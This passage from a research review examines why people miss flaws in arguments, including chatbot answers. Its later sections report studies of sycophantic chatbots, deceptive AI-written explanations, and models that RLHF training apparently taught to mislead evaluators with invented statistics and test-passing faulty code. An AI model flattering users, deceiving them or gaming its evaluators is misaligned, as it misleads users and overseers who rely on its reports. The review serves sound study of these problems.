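They objected to how researchers had compared percentages. In Evans's second experiment, students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 49 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 20 points when it was believable. Gaps like this shrink when people accept nearly everything, even if they can still tell valid arguments from invalid ones as well as before. A reader with a d′ of 1 might accept 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points.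 If she becomes so lenient that she accepts 98% of the valid ones, she will accept 84% of the invalid ones, which reduces the gap to 14 points even though her d′ is still 1.

Dube and colleagues also had people rate their confidence in each answer, which gives a fuller picture of sensitivity, and found that believability didn't affect sensitivity. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that an older model fitted the data better and that belief bias was more than a response bias. Dube and colleagues then defended their analysis.

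The largest reanalysis, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), mostly supports Dube. It combined 22 studies with 993 participants and allowed for differences between people and between arguments. Sensitivity was nearly the same for believable conclusions (0.62) and unbelievable ones (0.67). The d′ values for Evans's students do differ, but they come from small groups, and pooling answers from people with different thresholds can distort d′. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, also concluded that belief shifts the threshold.

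If that's right, people who accept a bad argument for a conclusion they agree with may still be able to tell that it is worse than a good one. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) describes a direct test in which people saw two arguments together and had to pick the valid one. A general readiness to accept arguments doesn't help them choose, and the first two experiments showed no sign of belief bias.

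But the average of 22 studies hides a difference between people. In one of those studies, 182 participants had also answered three problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Trippas and colleagues compared the 111 who solved at least one problem with the 71 who solved none. The first group had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions but 0.91 for believable ones. The second group's values were 0.49 and 0.55.

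So the more reflective people lost about a third of their sensitivity when they found the conclusion believable, although they still did better than the others. Evans's explanation would predict this, because not checking an argument makes no difference to someone who can't work out the logic but greatly lowers the accuracy of someone who can. This fits an earlier finding by Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, that believability affected accuracy on complex arguments but not on simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the effect on accuracy also appeared only among people of higher cognitive ability and when there was no time limit, conditions under which checking would have helped.

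### Arguments people care about

People tend to care more about political claims than about whether some addictive things are not cigarettes, and political arguments are seldom valid or invalid in the strict sense. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate an argument for each. People rated good arguments above those that committed fallacies, such as appealing to authority. But they also preferred arguments for claims they believed, and at its largest, this effect was bigger than the effect of argument quality.

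The comparison depends on how bad the bad arguments were, since worse ones would have made quality seem more important. The preference seems reliable. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists one successful replication. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same preference among 840 British adults, whose ratings of identical arguments about immigration varied with their attitude to immigrants.

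It is less clear whether agreement makes people worse at telling good everyday arguments from bad ones. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann found no such effect with one statistical method. With another, they found that people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones the more strongly they believed the claim.

### Intelligence and open-mindedness

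Stanovich and West's Argument Evaluation Test, from 1997, separates judging quality from taking sides. People first say how far they agree with a number of claims. Later they read short exchanges in which a fictional person called Dale defends one of these claims, a critic objects and Dale replies, and they rate how strong Dale's reply is. Experts have rated the same replies. A regression for each person then estimates

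rating = b₀ + b₁ × (experts' rating) + b₂ × (own agreement with the claim)

A high b₁ means that a person's ratings follow the quality of the argument, and a high b₂ means that they follow the person's own opinion. Stanovich and West found that b₁ was higher in people with more cognitive ability and in people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to look for reasons one might be wrong and weigh them fairly. Open-mindedness predicted a higher b₁ even among people of similar cognitive ability.

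In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed several kinds of experiments and concluded that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one series, people criticised flawed experiments whose results either suited or contradicted their opinions. People with more verbal ability gave better criticisms of both kinds, but they were harsher on the results they disliked by the same margin as people with less. In another study, the researchers found myside bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller among the more able students on any of them.

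Intelligence can help people notice flaws in arguments they agree with without making them less biased. Suppose an able reader catches 80% of the flaws in arguments she disagrees with and 60% in those she agrees with, while a less able reader catches 50% and 30%. Both have a gap of 20 points, so they are equally biased, but the able reader catches twice as many of the flaws in arguments she agrees with.

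One experiment in the review is a less convincing example of bias. Americans read that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle. When it was a German car, 78% thought the United States should ban it, compared with 51% who thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford Explorer. More intelligent participants showed the same difference. But some people may simply have been reluctant to tell another country what to do.

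Stanovich and colleagues also explain why more intelligent people do show less belief bias in tests of formal logic. Those tests tell people to ignore what they believe, and more intelligent people are better at doing so. Someone who reads a welcome answer from a chatbot gets no such instruction. However, the participants in these experiments were mostly university students, and testing only fairly able people will make any link with intelligence look weaker than it is.

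Open-mindedness may not help much either when nothing prompts people to be fair. In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Stanovich and West tested more than 1,400 students without warning them about bias. The size of the students' myside bias was also relatively independent of their thinking dispositions.

### Are numerate people more partisan?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, made a stronger claim, that skill with numbers can widen the gap. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. In one version it tested a skin cream:

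| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream still seems to work at first, because far more of its users got better than got worse. To notice the lower rate of improvement, a reader has to distrust that first impression and compare the proportions.

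Other participants were shown the same numbers, presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with changes in crime replacing changes in the rash. Partisans were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among less numerate people and about 45 among highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, stopping at their first impression if they like it and doing the calculation if they don't.

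Later studies disagree about the role of numeracy. Nurse and Grant (2020) found a pattern similar to Kahan's in Australians reading data about climate change, but a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) found little support for his claim. Lind and colleagues (2022) gave 1,015 Swedish adults figures about refugees and crime, and found a clear political bias that was smaller among numerate people. There is good evidence that people read data in favour of their own side, but whether numeracy reduces or increases this bias probably depends on the topic and the sample. Even on Kahan's account, numerate people do no worse at the task than others, but fail to use their advantage.

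### One's own argument, presented as someone else's

People usually agree with the arguments they make themselves, so agreement is hard to separate from authorship. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that changed who seemed to have made an argument while keeping its content. Participants solved a series of reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated what other participants had supposedly said about the same problems. In one case, the argument was actually their own, and the researchers had replaced the answer shown as theirs with a different one.

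Some participants noticed the switch. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They rejected their arguments more often when the answer was invalid than when it was valid, so they weren't just being contrary. People were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when they thought someone else had made them.

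This is encouraging, because it means many people can find flaws they missed while writing. But the switch made the argument seem to come from a stranger and also made it contradict what the participant took to be her own answer. Either change could have made her more critical.

The difference matters for chatbots because a reader can already agree with an argument that a chatbot wrote. If people are critical of arguments because someone else wrote them, they should be fairly critical of anything a chatbot writes. But if they are critical because they disagree, they will examine a chatbot's argument when it contradicts them and accept it without checking when it supports them. The learners who checked only the replies that conflicted with their beliefs are some evidence for the second possibility.

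Authorship is also less clear with a chatbot's argument than with a stranger's. Someone might ask a chatbot for the best case for her view, change a few words and send it to her boss. The chatbot has then supplied the premises for a conclusion she already held. She may well defend the argument as her own, although she has never had to work out whether the premises support the conclusion.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

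Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots across three experiments. Some chatbots agreed with the user and others argued back. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, and short conversations with these made their attitudes more extreme and made them more certain they were right. They also considered these chatbots unbiased and the ones that argued back highly biased.

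Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got a sycophantic response became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated these responses higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more.

Political and personal questions seldom have an answer key, so it is hard to check whether people who grow more confident about them also grow more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a task with a known answer, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with help from an AI system. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers" and sees only examples that fit this guess, such as 8, 10 and 12, will grow more confident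 even if the real rule is much broader. Ordinary chatbot behaviour held back discovery and inflated confidence about as much as deliberate sycophancy did. People who saw examples drawn at random from those that fitted the real rule discovered it about five times as often.

The flaw in such a conversation is what the chatbot leaves out. Every example it gives can be correct, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the omission.

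None of these three experiments measured whether people can detect a flaw in an argument they agree with. The researchers didn't plant false premises or invalid steps and count who found them, so there is no detection rate to compare with those for physics answers or medical advice. Rathje and colleagues came closest, tracing the effect on people's certainty to the one-sided facts that the chatbots presented. Such a selection can leave out facts that would change the conclusion. Users who called the agreeable chatbots unbiased apparently hadn't noticed the one-sidedness, or hadn't minded it.

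There is also little evidence so far that any particular trait protects people. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects remained after they controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI. This rules out some other explanations, but it doesn't show whether the effects are weaker in some people than in others. Actively open-minded thinking is an obvious candidate, since it is close to the opposite of what an agreeable chatbot encourages. But an open-minded user who asks the chatbot for the other side still depends on it to present that side fairly.

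## Does experience with AI make people better at noticing?

"Experience with AI" can mean how often people use it, how much they know about how it works, or how good they think they are at catching its errors. Frequent users might be expected to judge a chatbot's arguments better than newcomers, since someone who has used chatbots every day for two years has probably caught one inventing a book title or agreeing with her when she was wrong. But a sales manager may use a chatbot hourly, have no idea how it produces its answers and still consider himself hard to fool. Researchers often measure only one of the three, and sometimes give it a label that fits another.

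### Do frequent users catch more errors?

The results of two experiments with students seem to conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiment, statistics learners with less chatbot experience were less likely to report the planted errors, according to Stevens News. But in Deutsch and Oca's experiment, engineering students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer physics solutions correctly (ρ = −0.364). With only 38 students in that experiment, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero (about −0.05) to strong (about −0.6).

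The two results may not conflict, because most of the engineering students' mistakes came from rejecting correct solutions. If frequent users made most of those mistakes, they were too suspicious rather than too trusting. Li's more experienced learners may also have been more willing to object, which would have helped them in a study that counted reported errors.

The frequent users may also have known less physics. Students who find a course hard have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, and relying on it may keep them from learning the material. Or the two studies may cover different ranges of experience, and perhaps a little experience helps while heavy use doesn't. Some of Li's learners may hardly have used a chatbot before, which is unlikely for engineering students today.

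The researchers could test some of these explanations with data they presumably already have. Deutsch and Oca could count false acceptances and false rejections separately for frequent and occasional users. Li and colleagues could check whether experienced learners also reported more replies that contained no error. To find out whether frequent users know less physics, researchers would have to give them and occasional users a physics test without AI.

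### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that reliance on AI would first rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves.

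Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with only seven or ten seconds per round and without a clear view of the whole aircraft. In most of these rounds, after participants answered, an AI algorithm or a human analyst suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

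Horowitz and Kahn measured three kinds of background in AI and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity was how much people had heard or read about AI, knowledge was their score on two quiz questions, and experience covered programming and using applications they recognised as AI. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often people would change their answer after a suggestion from the AI.

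| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curves have the predicted shape, but they combine right and wrong suggestions, so they show how much people relied on the suggestions, not how well they detected errors. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most were poorly placed to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The curves therefore mostly show how people respond to suggestions they can't judge.

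Horowitz and Kahn do report one result about accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This could reflect better judgement, or the people with more background may have started out wrong more often. There were only two possible answers, so a right suggestion could only change a wrong answer. People who started out wrong more often would therefore have a higher share of improvements even if they followed every suggestion.

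It is also unclear how far reliance falls among people who know a lot. The 16% for the combined index appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the published coefficients imply about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The sample also included few experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

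### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked at wrong suggestions separately in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI suggestions, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the others 9.0%. About half the suggestions were wrong, so the cadets switched in roughly 8% of the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and the others in roughly 18%.

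The cadets had more background in AI, with an average index score of 0.41 compared with 0.25. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, although they acknowledge they can't prove it. But in their own regression, background in AI had almost no relation to following wrong suggestions once they accounted for which group a person belonged to. They tested only for a straight-line relation, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the original survey.

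The cadets differed in other ways too. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the others, and took part in 2025, three years after the original survey. They still followed fewer wrong suggestions after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so being better at the task is probably not the whole explanation.

It is unclear whether the cadets also ignored more good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct suggestions in about 45% of rounds. Only about half the rounds had a correct suggestion, so this would mean people rejected about nine in ten of them. The figure apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

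### AI literacy and overconfidence

Identifying aircraft involves no argument to check. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem but could send as many as they liked, and they chose the final answers themselves.

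Participants got about 13 problems right on average, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI. But they overestimated their scores by about four points. On average, they thought they had missed three problems when they had missed seven, so a typical participant must have had at least four wrong answers they didn't suspect. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, where they paid participants for estimating their performance accurately.

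When people work on such problems without AI, the lowest scorers usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared when participants used ChatGPT, possibly because their scores depended more on ChatGPT's ability and less on their own.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. They measured literacy with a 31-item questionnaire about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes the overconfident participants as those who "considered themselves more AI literate". The finding is therefore a link between two self-assessments, and people who tend to think highly of themselves will claim both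 to understand AI and to have scored well. So the result is a good reason to be wary of people's claims about their AI literacy, but weak evidence that knowing how language models work makes anyone less careful.

The chat records also show that people seldom asked ChatGPT to defend its answer, even on hard problems where it was often wrong. According to HIIT, most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often just copied in the question and accepted the answer. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that they "blindly trusted the system", but the records can't show this, since a person can check an argument carefully without typing anything. The interface also had a button for copying each problem into the chat, which made sending a single message the easiest approach.

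### What workers say about their own checking

People use chatbots at work for more varied tasks than exam problems. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) for work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of such tasks and reported thinking critically during 555 of them (59%).

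Workers also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. For each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task, the odds that they reported critical thinking fell by half (β = −0.69). The odds rose by about 30% for each extra point of confidence in doing the task themselves (β = 0.26) and by about 36% for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output (β = 0.31). Workers who generally reflected more on their work also reported more critical thinking.

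General trust in AI made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for workers' confidence in the AI for the task at hand. This suggests that many workers' trust depends somewhat on the task, so the same person might check a chatbot's legal advice but not its meeting notes. Consistent with this, 55 of the 319 workers said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, and 83 because they trusted or relied on the AI. Another 44 mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job.

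In their written answers, 114 workers mentioned cross-checking the output against outside sources, but only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. Some may have checked those sources without mentioning it. But if the numbers are roughly representative, most invented sources would go unnoticed.

However, a report of critical thinking isn't evidence that anyone noticed a flaw. Lee and colleagues used the term broadly, to cover setting goals and rewriting prompts as well as checking facts. A worker who softened the tone of an email could truthfully answer yes, and so could one who read a report closely but missed a false figure in it. The researchers didn't know which outputs contained errors, so they couldn't compare people's answers with the errors they caught.

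People may also misremember how much they checked, as many pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study misremembered the signs of a fire. Low confidence in the AI may be a result of checking and finding errors as well as a reason to check.

### Why use without feedback need not teach

People can learn from a chatbot's errors only if they find out about them. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 400 answers from the same chatbot in a year, and each gets 40 wrong answers. Ann notices 30 of the errors and Ben notices 10, so Ann would estimate that the chatbot is wrong 7.5% of the time, and Ben would estimate 2.5%. Ann has reason to keep checking. Ben seems to have good reason to check less next year, and if he does, he will notice even fewer errors. The same amount of practice could therefore make careful users check more and careless users check less, and a study that correlated use with error detection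 might find no relationship.

How much feedback people get depends on what they use the chatbot for. A programmer finds out quickly if code crashes, so she should get better at spotting errors that cause crashes. But she may learn little about code that runs and gives slightly wrong results. An unsound argument for a true conclusion produces even less feedback, because acting on the conclusion works out well, so nobody has a reason to recheck the reasoning.

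The quality of the finished work doesn't give people much feedback on their own ability either. A beginner used to be able to see her inexperience in her own essay. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice with AI can now produce work that looks like an expert's without becoming an expert. If she takes the essay's quality as a sign of her own skill, she will overestimate how well she can judge the next one.

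Heavy use of AI could even take away some of the knowledge people need to notice errors. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better in mathematics with ChatGPT's help, but 17% worse than a comparison group in exams. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about work, drawing on Bainbridge's older argument that automating routine tasks deprives people of the practice they need when something goes wrong. Such a loss would fit the lower scores of frequent users in Deutsch and Oca's survey if those students had let AI do much of their coursework, but the survey doesn't show whether they had.

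### Do people know how good they are at spotting errors?

There is no good evidence that people who think they are good at catching a chatbot's errors catch more of them. Deutsch and Oca asked their engineering students how confident they were that they could detect such errors. The more confident students tended to do slightly worse (ρ = −0.301), but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.066) and has the same weaknesses as the one for frequent use, so it is too weak to show that confidence does harm. Still, a correlation this negative would have been unlikely if confident students were much better than the others.

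In Lee and colleagues' study, workers who were confident in evaluating AI output reported more critical thinking. Both measures were self-reported, so the study doesn't show that confident workers were better at finding flaws. Self-ratings of subject knowledge were also poor predictors in two other studies. Students who rated their knowledge highly did no better on physics problems with ChatGPT in Krupp and colleagues' study, and students who claimed more expertise were no harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' study.

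Lack of feedback probably explains much of this. People can't know what share of errors they catch unless they know how many they missed. Ben noticed 10 errors and missed 30, but he is only aware of the 10, so as far as he knows he caught every one. Ann thinks the same of herself, although she caught three times as many as Ben.

Confidence in a particular answer can be more informative, because it may reflect how well someone knows the subject. Jones and colleagues' students were harder to argue out of a right answer when they were more confident in it. But Deutsch and Oca's students mostly reported high confidence in their verdicts whether they were right or wrong, including several who accepted a wrong solution.

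## Which machine-written arguments mislead even able readers?

Whether someone notices a flaw depends on the argument as well as the reader. All 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment rejected three clearly flawed proofs, but their training would have done little to help them spot an invented statistic about hospital admissions. Long, fluent or confidently worded arguments may also mislead people who could otherwise have found the flaw.

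### Bad logic and false facts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how people respond to made-up reasons. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could then change their rating. About half saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model that would argue for either verdict.

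A wrong verdict of "true" raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this partly reflects how much room people had to move. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 on the 1-to-5 scale can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

The researchers also split each explanation into premises and a conclusion and judged whether the conclusion followed. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other health care in the United States, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation was that the organisation was launching a bus tour for a different campaign. The researchers classed this as invalid because the tour wouldn't make the headline true. Another false headline was that Michelle Obama thought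 she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court. GPT-3's explanation was that she had predicted exactly that at a fundraiser, and the researchers classed this as valid.

People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

The result for false headlines fits the distinction between flaws a reader can find by logic and flaws she needs facts to find. She can reject the bus-tour explanation just by comparing it with the headline, but however good she is at logic, she can't reject the fundraiser explanation without knowing or finding out what Michelle Obama said.

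However, there were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so comparing valid and invalid explanations also meant comparing different headlines. One of the invalid explanations supported a headline claiming that Barack Obama had admitted to being gay and his wife was filing for divorce. Many readers would have doubted that headline whatever explanation came with it. A better test would give each headline both a valid and an invalid explanation.

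The paper's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also reports on about 600 people who judged trivia, bringing the total to nearly 1,200. For false trivia, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.50). But at least one of the printed examples has the wrong answer. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation it classes as deceptive is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can see it. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the study would have counted people who knew this as deceived.

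### Did reflection, distrust or knowledge protect anyone?

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who did better on three problems from an extended Cognitive Reflection Test were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Three problems measure reflection only roughly, and the researchers analysed reflection and validity separately, so reflective people may still have been better at discounting the invalid explanations.

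Shaw and Nave found that more intelligent people followed fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers, but their participants could check each answer with simple arithmetic. Readers can't work out what somebody said at a fundraiser by reasoning alone. Reflection may therefore help people with puzzles but do little to help them judge headlines unless it leads them to look something up, which these participants were not prompted to do.

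People who trusted the AI more were more swayed by its wrong verdicts when it gave no explanation. Explanations made the wrong verdicts more persuasive, but not significantly more so for trusting people than for distrustful ones. So distrust seems to have protected people somewhat from the verdict itself, but not detectably from the added effect of an explanation.

People who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation (β = 0.18, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, and accepting a detailed story may have made them feel knowledgeable. The researchers didn't test knowledge objectively, so the result doesn't show that real knowledge makes people easier to fool.

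Readers can catch a false premise by looking it up, but they may rely on the model's explanation instead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) who were checking factual claims. The crowdworkers relied too much on the language model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages a search finds.

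That makes sense, because a model that is wrong about a claim will often repeat the mistake in its explanation, while a passage written by someone else may contradict it. The finding is an average across all the crowdworkers, so it doesn't show whether the better-informed ones were harder to mislead.

### Length, fluency and a confident tone

Even a true explanation may do little to help readers judge how far to trust the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to each answer. It measures the calibration of both by the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

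The gap was much larger for people than for the models, and on multiple-choice questions people were mostly overconfident. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about reliability that readers didn't get from the standard explanations. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. These results are also averages, so they don't show whether readers who know the subject are less impressed by length.

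In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, presented in March 2026, length had a less regular effect. Participants rejected about half the flawed medium-length answers but only an estimated 31% of the flawed long ones, and even fewer of the short ones. The researchers suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot". But they sorted the answers by length after GPT-5 had written them, and each length had only two or three flawed answers on average. The medium-length ones may therefore have had errors that were easier to spot. The longest answer had only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

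The low figures are surprising because each planted conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it, so participants could find the flaw by comparing the two, without any outside facts. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues report that participants tended to defer to the conclusion instead of scrutinising the reasoning. Some may also have seen the contradiction but called the response correct because most of its reasoning was.

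The participants ranged from entry-level staff to firm partners, but the analysis didn't compare them by seniority or ability, so it can't show whether experienced analysts were better at spotting the switch.

Danry and colleagues found a case where longer explanations misled people less. When GPT-3 argued that a true headline was false, belief in the headline was 0.03 points higher for each extra word in the explanation. Explanations that were easier to read were slightly more persuasive (p = 0.05). Neither length nor readability had a significant effect for false headlines. More words can make an explanation look thorough, but they also give readers more claims that might conflict with what they know, so length need not have the same effect everywhere.

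Fluent writing may also make bad answers more convincing, as ratings by the physics students in Dahlkemper's study and the programmers in Kabir's suggested. Readers can't rely on a confident tone either, since the models that attempted olympiad problems wrote just as confidently when they failed.

### Training a model to win approval

Training can also affect which errors readers see. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of some convincing wrong answers, this training can make such answers more common.

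*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now long out of date. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.

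In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

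| Task | Accepted wrong answers, before → after training | Made a wrong judgement overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded for matching ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, rewarded for matching general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. About half the model's answers were right, so even an evaluator who accepted every answer would have been wrong only about half the time. The evaluators must therefore have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just readier to accept answers.

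They didn't put in less effort, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Training changed the kinds of flaws in the model's arguments. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, its causal fallacies subtler and its invented evidence more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Training removed many of the flaws a careful reader could find by logic alone, but left more of those she could find only by checking the passage.

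Something similar happened with the programs, which evaluators usually checked by looking for common mistakes and running a few simple tests. The trained model made fewer of those mistakes, and its faulty programs often passed all the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Experts often catch errors because they know where errors usually occur, and that knowledge will help them less if training has removed the errors from those places.

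Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators in each set-up made more mistakes after the training, but this doesn't show whether the best evaluators were affected less than the others. The time limit also limited how much ability could help. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

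### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the reading task. The training software cut the passages so short that, in about 87% of cases, they no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't reward it for doing so, but training could still reward answers that sounded right.

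Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluations.

Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. That may describe hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the model had to answer questions about text it couldn't see.

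The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not the finding that experienced readers accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when they read the model's arguments. The critique also says it is plausible that future models will learn to mislead people, but predicts smaller effects than Wen found.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5, a newer model, persuaded many undergraduates to abandon right answers, but it had instructions to argue for wrong ones. The study therefore shows that a model can mislead people when told to, but not whether training for approval makes its accidental errors harder to see. Such training may also encourage chatbots to agree with their users, which would give users another reason not to look for flaws.

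### Reading a model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text doesn't always show how the model reached its answer, so a reader may not be able to find the step where the model went wrong.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people to identify which steps in an AI's reasoning text influenced later ones. They determined the correct answers by testing how a later step would differ if an earlier one were different. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

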